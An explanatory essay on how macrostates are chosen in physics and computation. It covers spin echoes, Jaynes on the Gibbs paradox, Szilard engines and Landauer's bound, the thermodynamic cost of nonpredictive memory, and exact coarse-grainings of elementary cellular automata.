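Predicting one atom's path far in advance resembles the random function, and predicting the pressure resembles the vote. This is only an analogy, because the laws of motion were not chosen at random. For a real gas, the argument depends on the collisions between atoms.

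### Information that a macrostate leaves out

Since classical mechanics, unlike Life, never merges two microstates, the exact microstate of the gas still determines how the atoms were arranged an hour ago. J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy in terms of the probabilities of exact microstates. Liouville's theorem holds that a cloud of possible microstates keeps its density as it moves, which implies that Gibbs's entropy can't change in a thermally isolated gas (McGlynn, 2025). The cloud can still stretch into fine threads that reach everywhere in the space. On a coarse grid, these threads look the same as a cloud that has filled the space, so coarse-graining gave physicists an entropy that could rise.

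In the LessWrong post's account, an observer begins with good knowledge of the leading digits of every atom's position and velocity, and none of the later digits. As the atoms collide, the leading and later digits mix, and the observer's information shifts to relationships between digits, leaving hardly any about any one digit. Similarly, if a friend tosses two coins in secret and reports only that they match, the report carries one bit of information about the pair but none about either coin alone.

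In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn reported an experiment that recovers information of this kind. He used atomic nuclei in a magnetic field, each of which behaves like a tiny magnet that can rotate around the direction of the field. A radio pulse starts the nuclei rotating together, and their combined magnetism produces a signal in a nearby coil. The field is slightly uneven, so some nuclei rotate faster than others, and the signal fades as they drift out of step. Hahn then applied a second pulse. After a delay equal to the time between the two pulses, the signal came back as what physicists call a spin echo.

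A later version of the experiment, with a slightly different second pulse, is easier to follow. Suppose one nucleus makes one more turn per second than the average, and another makes one fewer. After a quarter of a second, the fast nucleus is 90 degrees ahead of the average and the slow one is 90 degrees behind. The second pulse swaps their positions, so the fast nucleus is now behind. Each keeps its own speed, so they are back in step a quarter of a second later.

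Just before the second pulse, the total magnetism is close to zero, as it would be in a sample whose nuclei had never been in step. The pulse produces an echo in the first sample but not in the second, so the total magnetism is not enough to predict the signal once an experimenter can apply the pulse. The missing information is in the relation between each nucleus's angle and the strength of the field where it sits, and cannot be found from any single angle.

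Hahn's nuclei hardly disturb one another, and one pulse turns all of them without anyone having to measure them. The echo still weakens as the wait gets longer, because the nuclei move through the liquid and affect their neighbours. To produce an echo in the argon, someone would have to reverse the velocity of every atom, and any error in the reversal would grow nearly 200-fold at each collision. Hahn's experiment therefore shows that a macrostate can omit information that is still physically present, but it gives no method for recovering that information from an ordinary gas.

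### Entropy and the variables an experimenter controls

The pulse gave experimenters a new way to act on the sample, which changed the macrostate they needed. Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that entropy always depends on what people can measure and control.

A barrier divides the box in half, with argon on one side and a different gas on the other, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the barrier, the gases mix and the entropy rises by one bit per atom, or 0.096 joules per kelvin for 10²² atoms. The rise is the same however similar the two gases are. If both sides hold the same gas, the atoms still mix but the entropy doesn't rise. The paradox is that a difference between the gases too small to affect anything else seems to determine whether the entropy rises.

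Jaynes found the answer in Gibbs's work of the 1870s. If both sides hold the same gas, putting the barrier back restores every property that was being measured, even though many atoms are now on the other side from where they began. If the gases differ, restoring the original state means getting each kind of atom back to its own side, which takes work. When the gases become identical, people mean something different by restoring the state, but nothing sudden happens to the motion of the atoms.

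On this account, the entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates it contains. Entropy is therefore a property of a class of microstates, so two experimenters who classify microstates differently can assign different entropies to the same gas without either being wrong. Jaynes contrasts entropy with total energy, which he regards as a real property of the microstate itself.

He illustrates the difference with an imaginary discovery. Suppose argon has always come in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 can pass through a rare material called Whifnium and A1 can't. Before anyone discovers Whifnium, chemists correctly assign no entropy to mixing two samples of argon, which agrees with every measurement they can make. After the discovery, an experimenter can fill one half of the box with A1 and the other half with A2, and replace the barrier with a Whifnium piston.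 A2 passes through the piston while A1 pushes against it. With 10²² atoms at room temperature, the expanding A1 does about 14 joules of work. A second piston, made of a material that lets through only A1, gives about 14 more. The total is about 29 joules, because each 14 is rounded down, and this matches the prediction from the new entropy of mixing.

An observer who knows nothing about the two kinds of argon would see the pistons turn 29 joules of heat from the surroundings entirely into work, while the argon begins and ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy. To this observer, the process appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics. An informed observer sees that the argon's entropy rose by as much as that of the surroundings fell. Jaynes adds that someone who knew of two varieties of A2 could produce the same apparent violation for the informed observer, and so on without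 end. He concludes that the second law should say only that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating the variables that define it.

Some people object that this makes entropy subjective. Jaynes replies that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on what they know about fish. How much work a person can get from a gas likewise depends on what they know about it, which he calls "not a paradox, but a platitude". (Keeping that knowledge in a memory has an energy cost of its own, which is the subject of the next case.)

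Textbooks of the time credited quantum theory with solving the paradox, because it treats identical particles as indistinguishable. According to *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026), physicists now commonly accept that classical physics can resolve it too, but they have proposed several ways of doing so, including Jaynes's. The example of the two kinds of argon illustrates his point about entropy but doesn't settle which resolution is best.

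He also says that experimenters can choose which variables to try, but the chosen variables must have reproducible relationships with one another, such as the law connecting pressure, volume and temperature. Whether a set of variables meets this condition is not up to the experimenter.

### Choosing macrostates for a purpose

Shalizi and Moore combine the observer's choice and the physical condition in one definition. The macrostates must be consistent with what the observer can measure, which is a fact about the observer. They must also form a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next macrostate depend only on the present one, which is a fact about the system. (They identify the result with the "causal states" that a later case covers.)

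For example, suppose the argon supports a heavy piston that bobs up and down, and an observer can see only the piston's height. When the piston is halfway up, it may be rising or falling, so its height alone doesn't predict the next reading. Two readings in a row reveal its velocity. If predictions still depend on earlier readings, the observer has to divide the macrostates further, perhaps according to the temperature of the gas. The observer can stop once earlier readings don't improve on predictions made from the current macrostate. Shalizi and Moore prove that the resulting macrostates are the best possible statistical predictors of the observer's measurements.

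Their definition ignores how much work the predictions require. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues, 2014) includes that work in a framework called state space compression. The scientist starts with a microscopic system and decides what to predict about it, how to measure accuracy, and how much weight to give each future time. The scientist then looks for three maps. The first compresses the microstate into a macrostate, the second moves the macrostate forward in time, and the third turns it into a prediction. The best maps minimize the total of the prediction errors, the computation needed to make the predictions, and the measurement or calculation needed to get the first macrostate.

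Thermodynamic variables do well by this standard. Simulating every atom could improve on a prediction of the argon's pressure over a microsecond from the three numbers by only a few parts in a billion, and would require tracking 10²² times as much data. But if the scientist wants to predict a sound wave in the box, the three numbers are useless, and the best macrostate must include the density in each region. Wolpert and colleagues make the same point about a flock of birds, where a scientist may care only about the flock's centre of mass. They describe the compression as a lossy code, but the lost information may have no bearing on the quantity the scientist chose.

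*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) derives the macrostates from the prediction task alone, without accounting for the computation required. For a given observable and number of future steps, two microstates belong to the same macrostate if they produce the same sequence of readings over those steps. The macrostates therefore keep exactly the distinctions the task needs.

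His model has one visible bit and an endless row of hidden bits that never change. At each step, a controlling process selects a hidden bit and copies it to the visible one. If it selects bits 2, 5 and 2 over the next three steps, then predicting the readings requires the present visible bit and hidden bits 2 and 5. The macrostate consists of these three variables and omits all the other hidden bits. Predicting the readings over another three steps might require a different set of three variables.

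Palessandro then asks whether anyone could know in advance which variables will ever matter. If the process selects bits 1, 2, 3 and so on, we know that every bit will eventually matter. If the process can run any computer program, no general method can decide whether a given bit will ever matter, for the same reason that no program can always tell whether a pattern in Life will die out. This limit applies only to infinite systems. In a finite system, the process must eventually repeat itself, so a search will always find the answer, though it may need more time or memory than anyone has. When an agent can't find the answer, derivability fails at a higher level, because the agent can't work out even which macrostate it will need.

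Palessandro's definition requires exact readings. In a gas, almost any change in the arrangement of the atoms alters some digit of the pressure, and so puts the gas into a different macrostate. Rounding the readings to three digits puts nearly all the microstates with a given energy, volume and number of atoms into the same macrostate. The task therefore yields the three familiar numbers only once someone has decided how much error to tolerate.

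### Do the macrostates belong to the gas or to the observer?

Wentworth calls his account of the gas "territory-first" because it is mostly about the gas rather than any particular mind. A human, a superintelligence and an alien with a very different mind would all end up using the energy, the volume and the number of particles, because chaos quickly makes everything else they might know useless.

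One objection is that an observer might care about something other than pressure, such as where one particular atom will be. The three numbers leave out the atom's position, but an earlier measurement of it helps the observer predict where the atom will be until it has had time to cross the box. This takes a minute or so, because collisions scramble the atom's direction within nanoseconds and keep it from getting far. After that, the observer can only say that the atom is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and even that requires knowing the volume. Following the atom continuously with a new instrument would work better, because the observer would keep getting new information.

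Critics of the territory-first view also point out that coarse-graining requires choices that the physics doesn't dictate, such as the size of the grid cells. In ordinary thermodynamics, cell size hardly matters. Halving the width of every cell in all six directions adds six bits per atom to the entropy of every macrostate, so the entropy differences between macrostates stay the same. Energy, volume and the number of atoms don't depend on the grid at all.

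The two kinds of argon are a harder test of Wentworth's claim, because the numbers of A1 and A2 atoms never change and chaos can't erase this information. The claim still holds, since it concerns the motion of the gas, which is the same whichever kinds are present. But it doesn't extend to everything someone might do with the gas. An observer with Whifnium pistons needs an additional variable that an observer without them has no use for. The two would disagree about the entropy by one bit per atom, but they would still agree about the temperature. Temperature depends on how quickly entropy rises with energy, and adding the same amount to the entropy at every energy doesn't change that rate.

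That definition also answers the objection that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a thin gas, temperature reflects the average energy of the atoms' motion, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and it contains no atoms. In both, temperature is defined by the relation between entropy and energy. Temperature is therefore less directly a property of atoms than the gas example suggests, though the observer still can't choose its value.

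The direction of time is more of a problem for the territory-first view. The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so the same reasoning should apply to the past. Someone who finds half-melted ice in a glass of warm water would then conclude that it was probably more melted a few minutes ago, which is absurd. To avoid this, many physicists assume that the universe began with very low entropy. History also matters in a small sample. In the spin echo, two samples with the same total magnetism respond differently to a pulse because of what happened to them earlier. Predicting from a macrostate therefore requires an assumption about how the system got there, as well as facts about its present energy and volume.

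Which variables are useful also depends on the timescale. For the first fifth of a nanosecond, the exact paths of individual atoms are predictable. Sound crosses the box in about a quarter of a millisecond, so density and flow matter on that scale. If one half of the box holds A1 and the other A2, the difference takes about a minute to even out. Over hours, heat leaks through the walls, so even the energy changes. Wentworth's three numbers describe the gas after its internal differences have faded and before outside influences change it.

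Some critics go further and describe physics as a patchwork of theories, each tied to its own scale, with no single description from which all the others follow. In the gas, the descriptions at different scales fit together well because the slower variables are the ones still changing after the faster ones have settled. The theories of light connect less neatly. Where curved glass focuses sunlight into a bright line, the ray theory predicts infinite brightness, while the wave theory predicts a pattern of fringes with finite brightness. Physicists still use rays to explain where that pattern lies. These critics seem right that a good description at one scale doesn't guarantee a neat connection to the next, but that doesn't imply that observers studying the argon over the same few minutes could choose any macrostates they liked.

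Wentworth lists several problems that his approach hasn't solved. It may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but it doesn't explain how to find the law or derive it efficiently from the microscopic details. A commenter on his post gives the example of methanol, which freezes at −98 °C. Nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it isn't −96 °C. People learn the figure by measuring it or simulating the molecules, so an agent that already knows temperature is the right variable may still have to run the experiment.

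## The energy cost of memory in a one-particle engine

An observer who can tell two kinds of argon apart can get work from a gas when another observer can't, but has to store the sensor readings. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard asked how much energy such knowledge requires, and simplified the problem to a gas of one particle. His engine has to store only one bit, so all the energy is easy to track.

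### One particle and one bit

The particle moves around in a box, and the surroundings keep the box at temperature T. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The engine slides a thin divider into the middle of the box, which ideally takes no work. This traps the particle in one half.
2. A sensor detects which half the particle is in, and a memory records the result.
3. The engine hangs a weight from the divider over one of two pulleys, depending on what the memory holds. The particle pushes the divider into the empty half and lifts the weight.
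4. When the divider reaches the end of the box, the engine removes it.

The particle loses a little energy each time it hits the retreating divider, and regains it from the warm walls. The pressure of one particle in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Adding up the work as the volume doubles gives kT ln 2 (ln is the natural logarithm), or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. This is enough to lift a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram by 0.3 micrometres. The engine can get at most kT ln 2 of work per cycle, and it reaches this limit only if the divider moves extremely slowly.

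The box ends the cycle as it began, but the memory has changed. If it hadn't, the engine could go on turning heat entirely into work forever, violating the second law of thermodynamics. *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines* (Still and Daimer, 2021) accounts for the memory's energy use by modelling the memory as a second one-particle box. The engine records "left" or "right" by compressing the second particle into that half of its box. Either compression takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so at best the engine recovers the work it used to set its memory.

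In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that clearing a memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit into the surroundings, a minimum known as Landauer's bound. A reset has to leave the memory in a standard state whatever it held before. The laws of motion never merge two microstates, so the difference between the two old states must pass into the surroundings. John von Neumann had suggested in 1949 that every elementary act of computing dissipates this much energy, according to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025). Landauer's bound applies only to operations that destroy information about their inputs.

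*Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) recounts that Szilard attributed the energy cost to measurement, while Landauer and later Charles Bennett attributed it to erasure. Still and Daimer show that the division between the two depends on how the memory is built. In the two designs below, which both include a reset, the total work averages kT ln 2. If the memory's two states occupy equal halves of its box, recording requires no work and the reset requires kT ln 2. If the standard state occupies four-fifths of the box, the reset requires no work on average. Recording then requires kT ln 4 half the time, when the particle must be squeezed from four-fifths of the box into one-fifth, and none otherwise. Some details remain in dispute. For example, *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) objects that Landauer and Bennett's account includes resetting the memory but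 omits resetting the piston.

### Memory that doesn't help to predict

The Szilard engine stores exactly the bit it needs. Many systems also retain traces of the past that are no use to them, and Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculated what this costs. They consider any small system driven by a changing signal, such as a molecule whose shape responds to the chemicals around it. At each step the signal changes first, and then the system's state responds. I_mem is the mutual information between the system's state and the present signal. I_pred is the mutual information between that same state and the next signal. With both measured in bits, the average work wasted as the signal changes is exactly

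kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred).

The reason is similar to the one in Szilard's engine. A device that can exploit the correlation between the system and the signal can extract up to kT ln 2 of work per bit. At the moment the signal changes, the system's state is still the same, but the device can now extract work only from that state's correlation with the new signal. Any additional work it could have extracted from the correlation with the old signal is lost.

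Suppose the signal has two bits. A coin toss sets the first bit at the start, and that bit never changes. A new toss sets the second bit at every step.

| What the system stores | I_mem (bits) | I_pred (bits) | Waste per signal change at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| First bit only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second bit only | 1 | 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

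Storing the second bit takes energy but doesn't help the system predict anything. If the first bit flipped one time in ten, a system that stored it would have only 0.53 bits of information about its next value, and would waste the energy equivalent of 0.47 bits per step. So even a useful memory wastes some energy when the world is only partly predictable.

A system with no memory also wastes nothing (last row of the table), so the result gives no reason to remember anything. It shows only that a system with a memory must use it to predict to be as efficient as possible.

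The formula covers the energy wasted at the moments when the signal changes. The system can waste more as it settles afterwards, so over a long run the nonpredictive information sets only a minimum for the total waste. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found in simple models that the waste falls to this minimum when the signal changes very slowly.

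Still and colleagues also assume that the system can't affect the signal. Embedded agents act on their worlds, so the formula doesn't directly cover them. The formula further assumes that the system's next state depends only on its present state and the new signal. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) drops that assumption and derives a related bound for models that generate a sequence one item at a time, where each item may depend on a long history. That bound concerns the statistics of the sequence, not the heat a chip gives off.

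### Choosing what to remember

The designer of an engine can choose what the engine stores in memory. *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) works out the best choice using three variables. X is what the engine observes, M is what it stores, and U is what it needs to know to extract work. Storing M takes at least kT ln 2 of work for each bit of I[M;X], the information in memory about X. Using M yields at most kT ln 2 of work for each bit of I[M;U], the information in memory about U. The difference between these two bounds is the minimum work wasted.

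Suppose Szilard's engine records which third of the box the particle is in, although only the half matters for extracting work. The record contains log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It identifies the empty half two times in three, but not when the particle is in the middle third, so it provides 0.67 useful bits on average and wastes the energy equivalent of the other 0.92. Recording only the half avoids this waste, but so does recording nothing, so minimising waste at a single temperature doesn't determine what to store.

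Two temperatures break the tie. If the engine forms its memory at temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′, each stored bit costs kT ln 2 and each useful bit earns kT′ ln 2. The memory that produces the most net work is the one that maximises

I[M;U] − (T/T′) × I[M;X].

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had already proposed this objective for compressing data in 1999 and named it the information bottleneck. The first term rewards useful information, the second penalises storage of any kind, and T/T′ is the weight of a stored bit relative to a useful one. The designer chooses the probability that each observation leads to each memory state. If all these probabilities are 0 or 1, the memory is an ordinary coarse-graining.

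A simple engine shows why other probabilities can be better. Daimer and Still (2023), in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*, bend the divider so that the particle's horizontal position, which is all the sensor can detect, doesn't always reveal which side of the divider it is on. A reading near the left end means left and one near the right end means right, but in a middle zone the two sides are equally likely. Suppose the middle zone takes up 30% of the box and T′ is twice T. Their formulas give these results for four possible memories, with net work in units of kT′ ln 2:

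| What the engine stores | I[M;X] (bits) | I[M;U] (bits) | Net work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 0.39 | −0.11 |
| Left zone, middle zone or right zone | 1.58 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| Left or right, with a coin toss in the middle zone | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Only the memory with the coin toss lets the engine extract more work than the memory uses. It is as useful as the left-or-right memory, because a reading in the middle zone gives no information about which side is empty. But it uses less work, since recording a coin toss takes none. To record a definite "left", the engine compresses the memory's particle into half of its box. To record a coin toss, it slides a divider into the middle of that box and leaves the particle where it is. The optimal memory at these temperatures raises the net work to about 0.06 by also recording the wrong side about one time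 in twenty when the reading is clear. Near-certain records take a lot of work, and here removing the remaining errors would take more work than the engine would gain.

Still and Daimer's engine has a straight divider that goes in at an angle. When it runs from corner to corner, even a perfect reading of the particle's horizontal position provides only 0.28 bits about which side is empty. A memory that records the left or right half stores one bit, but less than 0.19 bits of that is useful, so the memory uses more energy than it helps extract until T′ is about 5.3 times T.

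The optimal memory for the corner-to-corner engine depends on the temperatures. When T′ is twice T, it is best to store nothing. At a ratio of about 3, a two-state memory becomes worthwhile, but at first any reading can produce either state with nearly equal probability. As the ratio rises, the assignments become more definite, though never completely so, and at certain points the memory gains a third state, then a fourth, and so on. When the memory stores 2.5 bits, it captures 96.6% of the useful information.

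Given the shape of the divider and the two temperatures, the energy budget of these engines determines which lossy summary is best, including how much detail to keep and which readings to blur together. The summary isn't a set of macrostates, because the same reading can lead to different memory states. This counts against the claim that limited agents must work with macrostates. When memory uses energy at these rates, an agent does better with a partly random summary.

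In terms of the three questions, very little of the particle's position can be recovered from such a memory. The memory also isn't sufficient, even for the one fact the engine needs, because it leaves out useful information that would take more energy than it yields. Once the engine has the table of probabilities, it can easily derive the memory from a reading. But computing the table takes an iterative algorithm and requires knowing how X and U are related. Daimer and Still leave out the energy this takes, reasoning that an engine running for unlimited cycles can spread it thinly. An agent that had to learn the relationship for itself might never recover that energy.

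The physics that determines the summary includes a mechanism that someone designed. If the piston moved up and down, the relevant quantity would be the particle's height. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes the general point that thermodynamic results like these don't by themselves specify which learned distinctions are relevant. In the engines, the work-extracting mechanism determines which are relevant, as the payoff will for the forager in a later case.

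An engine's sensors can also miss something useful. *Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom* (2026) reports an experiment that extracted work from traces that past interactions had left in a system's surroundings. Under some conditions, the extracted work exceeded the energy stored in the visible variable. As with the spin echo, a description based only on what an instrument shows can understate what someone can do with the system.

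### Memory, time or energy?

Today's computers operate far above Landauer's bound. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) puts the switching energy of a bare transistor at 32 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 11,000 times the bound at 300 kelvin.

Erasing slowly isn't always enough to reach the bound. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment on the type of memory cell used in ordinary computers. The cells didn't reach the bound even when erasure was slow enough to count as infinitely slow. Earlier operations had left them out of equilibrium at the start of each erasure, which alone was enough to prevent it.

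Computers can in principle go below the bound by using reversible logic, which never destroys information about its inputs. The 2026 comparison notes that this requires more area and more time. An agent short of energy could therefore save some by using more memory and time, if it has both to spare.

The argon gas from the previous case suggests that an agent would run out of memory and time long before the minimum energy of erasure mattered. Erasing a record of the gas's microstate at Landauer's bound would release about 5,500 joules, enough to warm a cup of water by five degrees. At the transistor's 32 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit, erasing it would take 17 kilowatt-hours. But the agent would first need the twelve billion hard drives to hold the record, and writing it at a million billion bits per second would take 60 years, by which time it would be long out of date.

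The bound is just as far below the energy that learning uses in practice. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring a learner's efficiency by the epiplexity it gains per joule, with Landauer's bound as the benchmark. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 16 trillion bits. At kT ln 2 per bit, the minimum energy is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which a 100-watt bulb uses in half a nanosecond.

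*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) argues that Landauer's bound limits the complexity of any step in an agent's thinking, and that this forces agents to represent the world with discrete symbols. The limit is the agent's power multiplied by the time available, divided by kT ln 2. For a 20-watt brain at body temperature, this is nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which is too high to force the brain to use discrete symbols. Li also postulates the limit and applies it to the length of the shortest program describing the step, whereas Landauer's bound depends on how many bits the step erases. A very short program, such as "set everything to zero", can erase any number of bits.

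Energy does limit real machines, since batteries run down and chips overheat, but how much energy a bit takes depends on the hardware. Useless bits waste energy on any hardware, as they do in the engines. The advantage of random memories probably doesn't carry over, because an ordinary chip uses as much energy to write the result of a coin toss as to write a measurement. Blurring a record therefore saves no energy unless it also reduces the number of bits.

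The bound matters most for molecular machines. Still and colleagues give the energy from one molecule of ATP, which fuels many of them, as about 20 kT. A machine that wasted one bit for each ATP molecule would lose at least 3.5% of that energy, which natural selection could plausibly act on. They point out that some of these machines come close to 100% efficiency, but the evidence they cite is about turning fuel into motion and doesn't show that the machines also use memory efficiently.

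## Cellular automata and the patterns learned from them

The best memory for the one-particle engine depended on how much energy each bit required. In a cellular automaton, bits require no energy and the laws can be written on one line, so the effects of limited computing time are easier to isolate.

The simplest cellular automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. The eight-bit law for the ring of thirty bits was one of these. A rule lists the next value for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, the elementary cellular automata. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by listing the neighbourhoods from 111 down to 000 and reading the eight next values as a binary number. These seven matter here:

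| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 184 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wolfram also sorted the rules into four classes by how they behave over many steps, though the sorting is partly a matter of judgement. Class 1 rules, such as 128, settle into a fixed state. Class 2 rules, such as 15, eventually repeat or form nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as 30 and 146, look random. Class 4 rules, such as 54 and 110, produce small structures that travel across a regular background and interact.

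Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible. To learn the state of such an automaton after a million steps, you have to run it for a million steps or do another calculation that takes about as long. He thought that nature is full of irreducible systems, and that this explains why physicists struggle with complex systems. The definition is loose, because it is hard to compare the work done by different kinds of computer. Most of these rules have also not been proved irreducible. Rule 110 is the exception. It can run any program, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

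This looks bad for an agent with little time. But Wolfram's conclusion assumes that the agent wants to know every cell.

### Macrostates with an exact rule of their own

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), asked whether an irreducible automaton could still be predictable at a coarser level, and they gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a map that turns each possible block into one coarse cell. The map succeeds if the coarse cells follow a rule of their own. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then compressing the result must give exactly the same row as compressing first and running the coarse rule for one step. Robertson's test for a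 good coarse-graining was that the variables it keeps evolve by their own rule, and here a computer can check that case by case.

Rule 146 can be coarse-grained using blocks of three cells. If we replace each 111 block with 1 and every other block with 0, the coarse row follows rule 128, as one can check by hand.

Under rule 146, only the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 001 produce a 1. If a row of five cells leaves 111 in the middle one step later, each of its three overlapping neighbourhoods must be one of these. If the first is 100, the second begins with 00 and must be 001, so the third begins with 01, and both 010 and 011 produce a 0. If the first is 001, the second begins with 01 and also produces a 0. If the first is 111, the second begins with 11 and must be 111, and so must the third. A run of three 1s can therefore come only from a run of five. By the same reasoning, five come only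 from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block of three cells is full after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks, with a full block counted as 1.

Rule 128 can be predicted without simulating each step, a shortcut that rule 146 seems to lack. A block is full after t coarse steps only if all 2t + 1 blocks centred on it were full at the start. A run of 100 full blocks therefore loses one block at each end per coarse step and disappears after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146.

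Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that the map discards. Some differences between blocks die out within a few steps, so merging those blocks loses nothing about the long run. Other differences spread, and altering a block that isn't full, without filling it, can affect more and more of the row without limit. The change never affects the coarse row, because it never affects which blocks are full.

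However, an exact macrostate can still be of little use. If coin tosses set the first row, a block is full with probability 1/8. It is still full after three steps with probability 1/512, and after six with probability 1/32,768. Out of 10,000 blocks, about 1,250 are full at the start, 20 after three steps and probably none after six. Once no blocks are full, the coarse description remains a row of zeros, while the underlying cells keep changing in a random-looking way. Shalizi and Moore's warning about trivial accuracy applies almost exactly here.

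Rule 184 has a more informative macrostate. It works as a model of traffic on a one-lane road, where each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in pairs and keep only the number of cars in each pair: none, one or two. These counts have an exact rule too. Over two steps, one car crosses from a pair into the next if, and only if, the first pair contains a car and the next isn't full. The car's position within the pair makes no difference. For a random starting row, the counts keep 1.5 of the 2 bits in each pair, and they show where the traffic jams are. In the Game of Life, the number of live cells in a block wasn't enough to predict even the block's next count, so whether a count makes a good macrostate depends on the rule.

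### How many rules have them?

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of the four classes. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left with right or 0 with 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they could coarse-grain these too with more computing power.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of up to seven cells. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to map blocks of seven cells to 0 or 1, far too many to try one at a time, so their program assigns values to blocks one by one and abandons a partial map as soon as two of its values conflict. It searched every pair of elementary rules on an ordinary laptop and found 56 coarse-grainings that hadn't appeared with blocks of four or fewer, all of them with blocks of five or six. The 16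 rules left over from earlier searches still have no known coarse-graining, and nobody has a method for proving that a rule has none at any block size.

The figure of 240 makes the method look more successful than it is, because both pairs of researchers count a map as trivial only if it sends every block to the same value. Under rule 110, the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. A map that sends 01010 to 1 and every other block of five to 0 therefore gives a coarse row that is all zeros after one step. This counts as a coarse-graining to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0, but an observer learns from it only that 01010 won't appear. Song and Grochow point out that such a map exists whenever some block can't arise from an earlier row, and their new maps for rules 54 and 110 are all of this kind or its mirror image.

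The fully predictable macrostate that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for rule 110, the one elementary rule proved universal, is nearly useless. They looked for better examples among larger universal automata. One, designed by Albert and Culik, has 14 possible values per cell and a rule table with some entries left blank. If we fill the blanks so that those cells keep their values, a coarse version with four values works exactly. It tracks three kinds of persistent, stationary structure and ignores everything more complicated. A simpler, artificial example gives each cell two layers that don't interact, one following rule 110 and the other rule 128. The whole system is as irreducible as rule 110, but someone who cares only about the second layer can easily predict it.

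A macrostate can therefore discard detail that strongly affects the microstate and still have closed dynamics, even when the underlying system has no shortcut. In rule 146, knowing which blocks are full is enough to predict which will be full later, although little of the row can be recovered from it. An agent that has the map can make this prediction quickly. Finding the map is harder, because fully testing even one candidate for blocks of seven cells means checking 2²¹ (about two million) combinations of three neighbouring blocks, and the laws don't indicate which candidate to test.

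Many rules also allow several maps, so they don't single out one macrostate. Israeli and Goldenfeld agree with Shalizi and Moore that the system determines which maps work and the observer chooses among them.

They also conjecture, but couldn't prove, that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at some large enough scale. Their reason is that a table of what blocks do contains very little information for its size. For blocks of seven cells, the table has two million entries of seven bits each, nearly 15 million bits in all, yet a short program can generate it from the eight bits of the rule. In their numerical experiments, random automata with more compressible tables were more likely to have a coarse-graining.

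### Gliders as real patterns

Few of the patterns that people notice in automata are exact macrostates. A typical run of the Game of Life is hard to follow, but Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, points out structures that anyone can learn to recognise. Blinkers alternate between two shapes, and gliders, which consist of five live cells, move one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who follows the gliders can predict a good deal, but will go wrong whenever a glider hits something unexpected.

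The philosopher Daniel Dennett used such objects in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" to explain what makes a pattern real. On his account, a pattern in some data is real, whether or not anyone has noticed it, if a description of the data can use it to be more efficient than listing every bit. The description may contain errors, as long as it is still more efficient after accounting for them.

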